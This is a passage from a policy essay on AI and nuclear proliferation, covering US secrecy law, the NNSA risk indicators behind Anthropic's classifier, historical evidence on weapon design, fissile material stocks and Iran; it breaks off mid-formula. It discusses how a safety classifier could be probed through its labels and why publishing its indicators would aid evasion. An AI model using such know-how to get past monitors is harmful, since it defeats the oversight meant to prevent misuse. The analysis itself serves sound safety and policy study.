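In most rows, the boundary depends on the level of detail, not the topic, so a keyword filter that flagged every mention of plutonium would get most of this wrong. The lists are also only starting points, because "generally" means as a rule, and new information in a listed area can turn out to be classified or unclassified.

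DOE presumes that information about civilian reactors, including the nuclear fuel cycle, is unclassified. It excludes uranium enrichment technologies from this presumption because they can produce material for bombs, although ordinary reactor fuel also depends on them. DOE still presumes that general descriptions of how production processes work, including enrichment, are unclassified.

### Five questions and three boundaries

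The table uses examples to compare the legal boundary with NNSA's risk indicators and with a typical company policy that forbids help with developing nuclear weapons. The entries for the indicators are inferences because Anthropic has described them only in general terms.

| Question from a user | Restricted Data | Risk indicators | Company policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physics exercise on the energy released by fission | Presumed unclassified | Benign | Answer |
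| Coursework on how a power reactor stays stable | Presumed unclassified | Benign | Answer |
| How close is Iran to a nuclear weapon? | Outside the definition if the answer gives no technical secrets | Benign | Answer |
| How does uranium enrichment work? | Unclassified if general, presumed secret if it details critical steps | Benign unless other signs point to a weapon | Answer in general terms |
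| A request for the specifications of a weapon | An accurate, detailed answer is presumed secret | Concerning | Refuse |

All three boundaries give the same result for the physics exercise and the reactor coursework. They could differ if the student asked about a submarine's reactor. A detailed answer might describe military features that DOE presumes to be secret, but a monitor for weapon development might reasonably classify the conversation as benign because a naval reactor is not a bomb.

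The question about Iran mostly concerns politics, inspections and time. A secret US assessment of Iran's programme would be treated differently, because DOE and the intelligence agencies have their own category for information about foreign nuclear programmes. An analyst's estimate from public reports does not become secret just because officials have a better one. A classifier can still get such questions wrong, as Anthropic found when its classifier flagged conversations about Middle East news.

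The enrichment question is the hardest of the five. A one-paragraph explanation belongs in any encyclopedia, but a long conversation can move gradually from theory to engineering detail without any single question looking unusual. The law would apply to each piece of information, and perhaps to the combination. A classifier that processes the whole conversation can also respond to the shift toward engineering detail.

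The request for specifications shows that the law and the classifier assess different things. The Act restricts information, so it covers neither a question that contains no Restricted Data nor a refusal to answer it. The conversation is still concerning because of what the user requested.

Two further examples show that what is legally secret can differ from what a classifier should flag. Suppose a historian asks where the United States stationed certain nuclear weapons during the Cold War. DOE presumes that specific deployments are secret unless it has released them, so an accurate answer could be legally secret, but it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Suppose instead that a user says he wants to build a bomb and asks for a reading list of public textbooks. The request involves no Restricted Data, but any sensible monitor would flag the conversation.

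### Why the classifier can't copy the legal boundary

Using the law as a developer's standard would fail for several reasons, even with DOE's full cooperation. A developer might still want to use it because Congress and DOE have legitimate authority that a company lacks.

A classifier that contained nuclear secrets could reveal them. Suppose it flagged a statement only when it was both technical and correct. A user who could see the labels could try many versions of a statement and learn which was right. With *n* yes-or-no answers, a user can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so ten well-chosen questions would be enough to find a secret whole number between 1 and 1,000. Hiding the labels from users would reduce this risk but would not protect the classifier from theft. If someone could extract secrets from the classifier's weights, those weights might be classified matter, which Anthropic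 could not run on commercial servers.

Intent also plays a different role in the law than in a safeguard. It matters to a prosecutor, but the definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on it, so information remains secret no matter who asks about it or why. For a safeguard, the user's purpose is often the best evidence available. A stated wish to hurt people, or a sustained effort to get around refusals, can make an ordinary question concerning.

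People can also do harm with unclassified facts. An AI system could help someone plan a project, choose what to read or understand why an attempt had failed, all without stating a secret. DOE presumes that most technology for reprocessing nuclear fuel is unclassified, although reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel and governments have used it to make weapons. A classifier that treated everything unclassified as benign would therefore miss one of the main routes to fissile material. The rules on association and compilation cover unclassified facts only when the combined facts amount to something secret.

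NNSA's risk indicators avoid these problems because they describe conversations rather than secrets. NNSA wrote them so that it could share them with uncleared staff, which implies that the list itself contains no Restricted Data. The list is also not classification guidance, which prescribes whether specific information is secret. DOE's Office of Classification decides that for new information, except in private work, where the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides. So labeling a conversation "benign" or "concerning" does not change whether anything in it is classified, and a "benign" label does not protect a company from prosecution.

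An unclassified list can still be subject to controls. Under Part 1045, if an unclassified document contains topics from DOE's classification guides, agencies must limit access to people who need it. Whether NNSA's list contains such topics is not public. If it does, the government has a legal reason to keep the list private, in addition to the practical reason that publishing it would help people evade the classifier.

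### Information that is controlled but not secret

Between secret information and information that anyone may share, two sets of rules restrict unclassified nuclear information.

Congress created the category of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information in 1981 by adding section 148 to the Atomic Energy Act. It covers certain unclassified government information about the design of nuclear facilities, their security measures, and weapon designs or components that DOE has declassified. DOE can restrict such information if its release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft, sabotage or the illegal production of a nuclear weapon. A guard schedule at a plutonium plant would be an example.

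The category applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A model's own explanation of reactor physics would therefore not qualify, however detailed. But a model that repeated a leaked government security plan might be revealing controlled information. Restricted Data has no such limit, so the born-secret doctrine applies to private work, which this category generally excludes.

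Part 810 of Title 10 controls exports of nuclear technology and technical assistance. It implements a section of the Act that forbids Americans to help produce special nuclear material abroad without authorisation. The rules allow much ordinary civil nuclear business with listed countries but require specific permission for sensitive work, including enrichment and reprocessing, in any foreign country. They can also apply when an American company shares technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The government can therefore control reprocessing assistance even though much of the technology is unclassified.

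Part 810 exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research. That would cover most of what Claude can tell a student. But if a model combined public information into new engineering advice for a foreign enrichment project, the exemption might not apply, for the same reasons the Just Security article gives about military and dual-use exports. The article does not discuss Part 810, and DOE does not appear to have said whether an AI answer can count as technical assistance.

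A company would struggle to apply these rules automatically. Just Security points out that export decisions depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misrepresent, and on technical analysis that can take an expert hours. The company could refuse all questions in the controlled fields, but that would make the model much less useful for legitimate research. Just Security recommends that regulators focus on the most sensitive technologies and accept that no filter will catch everything. That would bring export control closer to NNSA and Anthropic's approach of looking for signs of a serious problem instead of deciding the legal status of every sentence.

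These controls may also outlast the rules on secrecy. The Department of Energy's pending proposal to put expiry dates on its regulations covers the secrecy rules in Part 1045, but not Part 810 or the rules on Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information in Part 1017.

### Whether outsiders can check the boundary

If neither secrecy law nor export law determines the classifier's boundary, the officials and employees who wrote and applied the indicators do. This leads to an objection about accountability:

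1. People should be able to challenge a rule that affects what they may ask and who reads their conversations.
2. To challenge a rule effectively, they need to know what it is and why it exists.
3. NNSA's indicators are private, and some of the reasons behind them are secret.
4. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the boundary is sensible, too broad or full of gaps.

Only people with access to Restricted Data or its related categories can use Part 1045's formal procedure for challenging secrecy decisions. Anyone else can write to DOE with a question or propose that it declassify something, but an outsider may not know enough about the secret to make a good case. A user whose conversation Anthropic flags has even less recourse under these rules, because the flag is a company's decision about its own service, not about secrecy.

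The reply begins with the third premise. Some reasons have to remain secret, since explaining why an answer would help a weapons engineer could itself help the engineer. But there can still be public limits on what officials may do. DOE publishes its criteria, its presumptions and a list of what secrecy may not be used for, which includes withholding information that bears solely on public health and safety. Nothing similar is public for the indicators, but NNSA could publish principles for them without publishing the indicators themselves.

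Outsiders could also test the classifier without knowing the reasons for its boundary. The fourteen areas that DOE presumes to be unclassified would make a good public benchmark for false positives. Independent physicists, historians and reactor engineers could write innocent questions in each area, and Anthropic could report how many its classifier flagged. A high rate for civilian reactors would show that the boundary was too broad, whatever NNSA's secret reasons for it. Anthropic could publish only the totals for each area, to limit the risk that labels on individual questions would reveal secrets.

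The same method would not work for false negatives, which reviewers with security clearances need to check. Outsiders can recognise an innocent question about a power plant, but they often can't tell which answers would most help a weapons programme, and they shouldn't write large collections of such answers to find out.

Anthropic and NNSA have published neither kind of review, so the objection is right about the present arrangement, but it does not show that keeping a boundary secret makes accountability impossible.

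## Whether AI knowledge brings anyone closer to a nuclear weapon

A government or terrorist group that already had enough fissile material for a bomb would still have to design and build the weapon, and it might turn to an AI system for help. The system could recall nuclear secrets from its training data. It could also work secrets out or assemble them from public science. Or it could replace practical skill, so that inexperienced people could do work that normally takes years of training.

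Reciting secrets, deriving them and solving practical problems are separate abilities, though people often argue about them as if they were one. A model that had memorised a leaked document could recite it without knowing enough physics to notice a mistake in it. A model that had never seen a secret might still derive one, as a good physicist might. A model that could do both might still be unable to help a technician whose equipment keeps failing for a reason nobody has written down.

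The distinction also affects which safeguards make sense. Deleting documents from the training data prevents a model from recalling them, but does much less to stop it from deriving the same information and almost nothing to stop it from coaching someone through ordinary workshop problems.

### The missing-data objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. She criticised Anthropic's project in an October 2025 article by Gault (2025), *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. According to the AI Now Institute, she considers the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". Her objection has five steps:

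1. A language model is only as good as its training data.
2. Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.
3. Claude therefore has no nuclear secrets to reveal.
4. If NNSA's testers got no secrets out of Claude, that shows only that the data was missing, not that the safeguards work.
5. A classifier that guards those secrets is therefore pointless.

Step 4 is sound, because testers who get nothing dangerous from a model that has no dangerous knowledge have not shown that its safeguards work. But the step is conditional, since neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published what the testers found. NNSA learned enough from the testing to write its risk indicators, though it may have learned more about how to recognize dangerous questions than about Claude's answers.

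Step 2 is probably true of most secrets, but not all. Anthropic could not lawfully keep classified documents on the commercial computers where it trains Claude, but some secrets have reached the public, such as those in the weapon reports found on open shelves at Los Alamos in 1979. Anthropic can't check its training data for others, because its staff without clearances could not recognise them and NNSA's experts are not allowed to confirm them.

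Step 5 doesn't follow from the earlier steps, even if they are true. The classifier could still help Anthropic find dangerous users, because it can flag someone seeking a weapon even when Claude has nothing useful to give them. Khlaaf's objection is much stronger against the claim that only the classifier stops Claude from leaking secrets.

The most important weakness is in step 1. The step is correct for recall, since a model can't recite a document it has never seen. It may not hold for derivation, because a model might reach a conclusion that appears nowhere in its training data.

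### Whether models can go beyond their training data

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) cited research in which language models had produced new proofs and algorithms. They thought the common sceptical view that models can't produce new scientific knowledge, because they learn from existing knowledge, was weakening.

The evidence against it is now much stronger, at least in mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors.

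Progress in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to engineering. A computer can fully check a formal proof but not a weapon design, because whether the design works depends on how real materials behave. Models also do worse on open-ended research questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' results.

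Accuracy is a separate problem. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that language models are too unreliable to help license reactors, where even tiny errors could compromise safety. Some of the research it cites dates from 2024 and 2025, so it describes older models.

Even if today's models made as many errors, those errors would be a bigger problem for a reactor regulator than for a weapons programme with experienced staff. The regulator needs every figure to be right, but experienced staff can discard nine bad suggestions and use the tenth. A novice can't tell which suggestion is good, so errors do most to hold back the people with the least expertise.

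### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responds to the missing-data objection by saying that the classifier was designed with future models in mind. It gives a similar reason for the whole project in its announcement, saying that it wants to watch whether increasingly capable models can give users "dangerous technical knowledge".

This is a good answer about derivation, since a more capable model can get further with the same public science, but a poor one about recall, since being more capable doesn't give a model documents it never received. Khlaaf and Anthropic are therefore mostly arguing about different abilities, and both can be right. Neither argument provides evidence about practical skill.

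There is also a sensible case for building the classifier early. Sixteen months passed between NNSA's first tests of Claude and the announcement of the classifier. If Anthropic had waited until a model was clearly dangerous, people could have used that model for more than a year before a comparable safeguard was ready.

But a defence based on future models is hard to test. If today's models prove harmless, Anthropic can say that the danger is still to come, and it could say the same next year. The defence would be more convincing if Anthropic named the abilities that would make the classifier necessary and reported how close each new model came to having them.

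### The Nth Country Experiment

The best historical evidence on derivation comes from the Nth Country Experiment. In spring 1964, the laboratory at Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates and no access to weapon secrets to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The name came from US officials' questions about which country, and how many, would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified US documents, has published what the government has released about the experiment.

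The physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had to avoid all classified information but could ask for unclassified technical support and computing. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the managers worried that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might give away a secret. An NNSA expert's follow-up question to Claude could do the same. The physicists also needed security clearances, because anything they designed would be classified from the moment they created it.

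The laboratory expected the experiment to take a year, but it took three. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team chose the harder of two known types of bomb, partly because it seemed a more interesting problem. Their design went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, but nobody built it.

The surviving records differ on how well the physicists did. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, called the experiment a success when introducing briefings for officials. Dobson later recalled Frank telling the team that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

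Two other Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, wrote that the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted, and that the laboratory's own calculations, made with computer codes the physicists could not use, differed from theirs. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes both reviewers and concludes that the outcome remains undetermined. It also cites the historian Alex Wellerstein, who found no sign in the summary report that anyone but the physicists expected the design to work as planned.

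Frank's remarks to officials, in a separate document, partly answer Wellerstein, since at least one experienced designer did call the experiment a success. But the government has removed the technical conclusions from both documents, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone settled the reviewers' doubts.

The physicists also reported possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature. Some of the information they used may therefore have been leaked secrets, which would make the experiment partly a test of recall.

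Even with these doubts, the experiment is better evidence than the Princeton student's paper, because weapons designers reviewed the result. It suggests that by the 1960s public science contained much of what a capable team needed to design a weapon on paper. This supports the sceptical view that if three physicists could get that far in a library, a chatbot adds little.

However, when Frank was asked at one briefing whether any three physicists could have succeeded, he suggested not. The laboratory had chosen carefully, and its three recruits were in the top quarter of US physicists with doctorates. If a model could provide similar ability, more groups could produce a plausible design.

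Which view is right depends on who is using the model. The experiment took about three person-years. Saving that much work would matter little to a government with its own physicists and a programme that employs thousands of people. A small group without a physicist might in theory gain a great deal, but it would also be the least able to judge whether the design was any good.

### What written knowledge leaves out

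Frank also warned officials that a design on paper was only part of the task. After the Second World War, many people believed a few sheets of paper were enough to give another country the secret of the bomb. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people thought passing on real understanding was much harder.

MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on a similar idea to argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. They argued that tacit knowledge exists in people, not in documents, so it disappears if designers train no successors. They based this partly on the history of attempts to copy the first American design. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recount that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among Europe's best, and Stalin gave their work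 top priority, but they still took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

The Soviet case doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in an economy ruined by war. Several British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and presumably brought some tacit knowledge home, yet Britain also took longer than the project had to build a bomb. That suggests shortages of industrial capacity and money caused part of the delay in both countries.

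Interviews with American weapons designers are more relevant to AI. By the 1990s, the laboratories had put much of their explicit knowledge into computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that number was falling.

Those programs performed calculations, but a designer had to decide what to calculate and whether to believe the answer. A language model can at least attempt those decisions. The interviews show that software containing expert knowledge didn't replace experts in 1995, but they are weaker evidence about software that can discuss a problem and suggest what went wrong.

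MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledged that their findings did not rule out someone making a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts, as South Africa had done to some extent. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier for a group that would settle for a crude bomb than for a state that wants a reliable arsenal.

How much AI could lower the barrier depends on what "tacit" means. Carrigan quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", which covers two different situations. Designers may never have recorded why they preferred one material to another but could explain it if asked, whereas a cyclist can't explain how to balance well enough for a beginner to ride after reading the explanation.

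A model might infer the reasons that designers left unstated from related public work. It can't teach a skill like riding a bicycle through words alone, though it could shorten the practice needed by diagnosing mistakes, as a good coach does. Automation can also make a skill unnecessary, as happened with the polymerase chain reaction.

### The present debate about expertise

Political scientists disagree about how much AI matters for the spread of nuclear weapons. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, expects the net effect of AI and other new technologies to be small. He argues that a country that gets access to a technology must still put it to use and fit it into an existing programme, while other countries try to stop it. Many countries fail because they lack tacit knowledge or absorption capacity, his term for the money, institutions and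 trained people needed to use an invention.

Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan, who stole plans for uranium centrifuges from a European company and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The example concerns the production of fissile material, but it directly tests whether documents can replace skill. Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain the designers' choices. The stolen plans may have slowed Pakistan down. Montgomery cites Scott Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's eventual centrifuge took six years to develop, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took two years on average.

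Khan complained that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how to use what he had supplied. North Korea did better because it chose a superior design and quickly began making the parts itself. The same help was more useful to a country that already had industrial skill.

Allison and Herzog are more worried. They argue that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme needs, and they cite several works on this possibility, including *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (2025), by Kaplow and Musto. Allison and Herzog write that, in the worst case, the most capable systems could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years.

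They give three main reasons. AI companies earn more by making models good at all of science, so abilities relevant to weapons will improve even though nobody is paying for them. Countries will find AI easier to adopt than earlier technologies because many people already use it, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. And models can guide less experienced staff through work that once required an expert.

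The point about commercial incentives is the strongest of these, and the 2026 mathematical results fit it well. It also helps explain why keeping secrets out of the training data may not be enough.

The comparison with drone racers is less persuasive. The racers had spent years practising the skill the army needed, while people who use chatbots have practised asking questions. That practice may help a country adopt AI, but it doesn't show that its technicians could carry out what the AI described.

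The claim that models can guide inexperienced staff matters most and has the least direct support. Allison and Herzog's sources on tacit knowledge include a philosophical paper by Budding about what language models know. But even if a model has tacit knowledge, someone who reads its answers may not gain a machinist's skill. Allison and Herzog also acknowledge that models' expertise is often narrow, and that complex, high-stakes work still needs human review. Their simulations of whether countries could hide weapons programmes assume different rates of progress, so they can't settle whether the claim is true either.

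Montgomery's example has its own weakness as evidence about AI. Khan's plans were poor, and engineers couldn't get answers to follow-up questions from them. A good model can explain the reason for a choice, suggest a substitute for missing equipment and respond when the first attempt fails. It might provide some of the explanation Pakistan lacked.

AI will therefore probably replace explanation and diagnosis before it replaces hands-on skill, and it would still meet only part of a weapons programme's needs. Dennis lists physicists, chemists and specialists in materials and electronics, but also money, processing plants and institutions that can manage a large construction project. *Revolution or Evolution* (Zarka, 2026), a guide for diplomats to the next five to ten years, also lists human expertise alongside equipment and specialised facilities. Of these needs, AI can most directly replace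 some of the expertise.

### What developers have measured

No AI developer appears to have published a measurement of nuclear uplift. Measuring it would require comparing similar people doing the same task with and without an AI system, not just testing a model's nuclear knowledge.

The nuclear evaluations that developers have described fall well short of this. OpenAI's assessment of o1 used no secret information. In the Claude Opus 4 system card, published in May 2025, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear evaluations itself and relied on NNSA's. NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results. Anthropic's system cards from May and September 2026 describe no nuclear evaluations.

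The public doesn't know how the newest models perform on nuclear tasks. The lack of published results isn't evidence that the models are safe or dangerous, because NNSA would have reason to keep either finding secret.

Secrecy also discourages others from doing the research. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum held workshops with nuclear security experts, who said it was hard to make progress without extensive expertise and access to highly classified information. According to the forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, the participants avoided this problem by discussing the security of nuclear sites and materials instead of weapons development. The forum hopes to design evaluations that need no classified information, but those would measure a different risk.

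In biology, at least one randomised trial has tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. It was published in February 2026 and compared novices working with and without help from mid-2025 models. A similar nuclear trial is unlikely. Participants would need security clearances, as the Livermore physicists did, because a successful answer could be Restricted Data. Testing whether participants could build a weapon, rather than just design one, would be unacceptable anywhere.

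NNSA could still repeat the design part of the Livermore experiment in a classified setting. It could give one group of physicists a current model and another group only a library and ordinary software. Weapons designers could then grade the results without knowing which group produced them. Repeating the comparison with people who had less training would show whether the model helped them more. These comparisons would not measure practical skill, but the agency could test that separately with harmless engineering tasks that people usually learn by doing.

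The details would have to stay secret, but the main result might not. In the 1960s, the government classified almost everything about the Nth Country Experiment except that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded. NNSA could publish a similarly short statement about AI, giving the number of participants and whether those with the model did better. If they did much better, the agency would have good reason to wait until the developer had fixed the problem, because announcing the result earlier would reveal which model to use.

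## Whether scarce fissile material makes AI restriction less urgent

A group that designed a sound weapon with an AI system's help would still need fissile material to build it. That is the basis of an argument against worrying much about what AI systems reveal:

1. A nuclear weapon does not work without fissile material.
2. Producing the material takes large facilities that other governments can detect, and the only other ways to get it are theft and transfer from a government that has some.
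3. AI does little to make production, theft or transfer easier.
4. Restricting what AI systems reveal about weapons therefore does little to prevent nuclear weapons.

Nobody disputes the need for fissile material, but the other premises are truer of some actors than of others.

### How much material there is

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. It plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, because someone would have to enrich the uranium further before it could be used in a weapon.

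The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...", including an allowance for losses in manufacturing. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains that people often mistake this for the least material a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, which would be expensive for an agency already short of money.

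The world has a great deal of fissile material, and it is scarce only for those who don't already own it. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an international panel of independent experts, estimates that at the start of 2025 there were about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and about 570 tonnes of plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. The plutonium alone comes to about 71,000 significant quantities.

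Nuclear-armed states hold nearly all the highly enriched uranium. Other countries had only about 4 tonnes, all under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. Even with the 3.8 tonnes of French civilian material that European inspectors monitor, less than 1% of the world's highly enriched uranium was under international safeguards. About 29% of separated plutonium was under safeguards or some other monitoring. International inspectors can therefore warn that a country without nuclear weapons is diverting material, but only the owner's guards protect most of the material a thief might want.

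### Theft and transfer

Trafficking records suggest that these guards usually succeed. The IAEA's database contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of them were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Most seizures of weapons-usable material involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994.

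A weapon requires far more than a few grams of fissile material. Someone who bought plutonium 10 grams at a time would need 800 purchases to collect one significant quantity, and any of the sellers might be a swindler or a police officer. An older count of incidents is similar. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* lists 290 incidents related to trafficking or malicious use since 1993, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium.

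More recent annual figures show no obvious surge. Countries reported 147 incidents for 2024, of which three were probably related to trafficking or malicious use, and the intent behind another 21 was unclear (IAEA, 2025). They reported 236 incidents in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to retrospective reporting, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

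These figures cover only seizures, so they miss any smuggling that succeeded. The IAEA does not know how many sales have gone through. It describes most traffickers as opportunists with little planning or technical skill, though a few in the past decade were better organised. A busy market in weapons-usable material would probably have led to at least one seizure of kilograms in three decades. The lack of such a seizure is fairly good evidence that no such market exists, but it can't rule out a single successful theft.

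AI does not obviously change this. A thief needs access to a guarded store, usually through an insider, and a chatbot can't provide that. Whether a government gives material to another country or a terrorist group is a political decision, and the main deterrent is what would happen if others traced the material back to that government.

Policy could make material less scarce even if AI doesn't. IPFM reports that in May 2025 the United States ended a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium, and made the plutonium available to industry. Many designers of advanced reactors want uranium fuel enriched to just under the 20% threshold. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes a March 2026 shipment of 1.7 tonnes of such uranium from Japan to the United States. It contained at most 340 kg of uranium-235, or about four and a half significant quantities of low-enriched uranium. A thief would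 still have to enrich it further, but more shipments mean more material to guard.

### Secret production

Most countries have promised in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons not to build nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections of their civilian sites. Inspectors compare operators' records with the material on site, and use seals and cameras between visits. Some governments also share what they learn from satellites and intercepted communications. Allison and Herzog say this system has succeeded since the Cold War because fissile material is hard to get and the plants that make it are visible.

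The system has failed at times. Inspectors largely missed a big secret programme in Iraq, which came to light in 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives its inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Allison and Herzog count four secret efforts beyond basic research uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, but the number still hidden is unknown.

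Detecting a weapons programme also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, but North Korea built nuclear weapons even though the world knew about its programme. The bottleneck argument holds only if some other government is able and willing to stop the production it detects.

### What scarcity does to the arithmetic

Suppose that *m* is a group's chance of getting enough fissile material, and *k* is its chance of building a working weapon once it has the material. Its chance of success is

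*m* × *k*.

Now suppose an AI system doubles *k* from 0.3 to 0.6. All these numbers are invented.

| | Material is very scarce (*m* = 0.001) | Material is fairly easy to get (*m* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without AI | 0.0003 | 0.15 |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.0006 | 0.30 |
| Absolute gain | 0.0003 | 0.15 |
| Relative gain | Doubled | Doubled |

Scarcity makes the absolute gain 500 times smaller but leaves the relative gain unchanged. The claims that AI "doubles the risk" and that it "adds almost nothing" could therefore both describe the first column.

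For most decisions, the absolute gain matters more, so a government with a limited budget would do better to protect against the threat in the second column. But even a small absolute gain can justify a cheap safeguard if the harm is large enough. If a nuclear explosion would kill 100,000 people, the extra 0.0003 in the first column adds 30 expected deaths per serious attempt. The fourth step of the argument therefore doesn't follow from scarcity alone, because it also depends on how destructive the weapon is and what the restriction costs.

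The formula does not account for a possible link between *m* and *k*. A group that is confident it could use plutonium has more reason to look for some. If the same AI system also doubled *m* from 0.001 to 0.002, the chance of success would quadruple from 0.0003 to 0.0012.

A coup or a collapsing government could suddenly leave a store of material unguarded, and *m* would jump for anyone nearby. People would still have any knowledge an AI system had already given them. A safeguard may therefore have to be in place while material is still scarce, even if it seems unnecessary then.

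### Iran's unverified uranium

Iran is an example of a country that already has the material. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports a similar estimate from Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. He said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as 10 bombs if it decided to weaponise, but that this did not mean it had one.

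The IAEA no longer knows where the uranium is, according to a confidential agency report of 13 November 2026 described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The report also lists 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium that inspectors can't verify. Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that "there has been no diversion" of declared material. He did not accuse Iran of diverting any, and Iran denies wanting a bomb. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

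Iran's case also tests the claim that other governments can detect production. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, cites a Reuters report that the plant's exact location is still unconfirmed, though diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels. Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels but can't show whether the plant contains nuclear material. Seventeen months after Iran declared the plant, the world knew little about it beyond its existence, even though Iran was under more scrutiny than almost any other country.

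If Iran can still reach its uranium, the main task left is weaponisation, which is harder for outsiders to observe than the production of fissile material. Allison and Herzog point out that enrichment and reprocessing can give off detectable emissions or need large plants, whereas weaponisation can take place in small laboratories or at scattered sites. This is why inspectors have concentrated on fissile material.

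The IAEA estimates that a country could convert highly enriched uranium compounds into finished metal components in one to three weeks. But it assumes that the country already has working facilities and tested processes, and has manufactured, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts. Most of the work that an AI system's explanations might help with comes before this point. A country that hadn't done this work would need longer, and AI might shorten the delay.

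AI probably wouldn't make much difference to Iran, though. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, so it probably has its own experts and records. It may lack working facilities more than knowledge, since Israel targeted a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan in June 2025. The Arabic newspaper report *Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful without inspectors* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) says Grossi had seen no sign in October that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear sites. An AI system could advise engineers on rebuilding a plant, but it couldn't supply the equipment or protect the site from another air strike.

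So a lack of fissile material does not hold Iran back the way it does a terrorist group, but AI might still contribute little because Iran has its own scientists. A country that had similar material but lacked that expertise would be a greater concern.

### A race between hiding and detecting

The claim that AI does little to help with production is harder to judge than the claim about theft. Allison and Herzog think language models could eventually guide decisions about enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. Combined with 3D printing, the models might let countries make parts that export controls now stop them from buying. AI could also help a government disguise its purchases or plan activities that are harder to detect.

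Producing fissile material still takes uranium, electricity, buildings and skilled workers. Pakistan had stolen centrifuge plans and still took years to produce a machine that worked. But AI could weaken the bottleneck argument without making production easy, if it made a plant small enough, or purchases ordinary enough, that nobody noticed in time.

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this problem. One index, *P*, stands for the tools that help a country build a weapon in secret. Another, *D*, stands for the tools that help others detect the attempt. They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 in 2025, so the gap

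*P* − *D*
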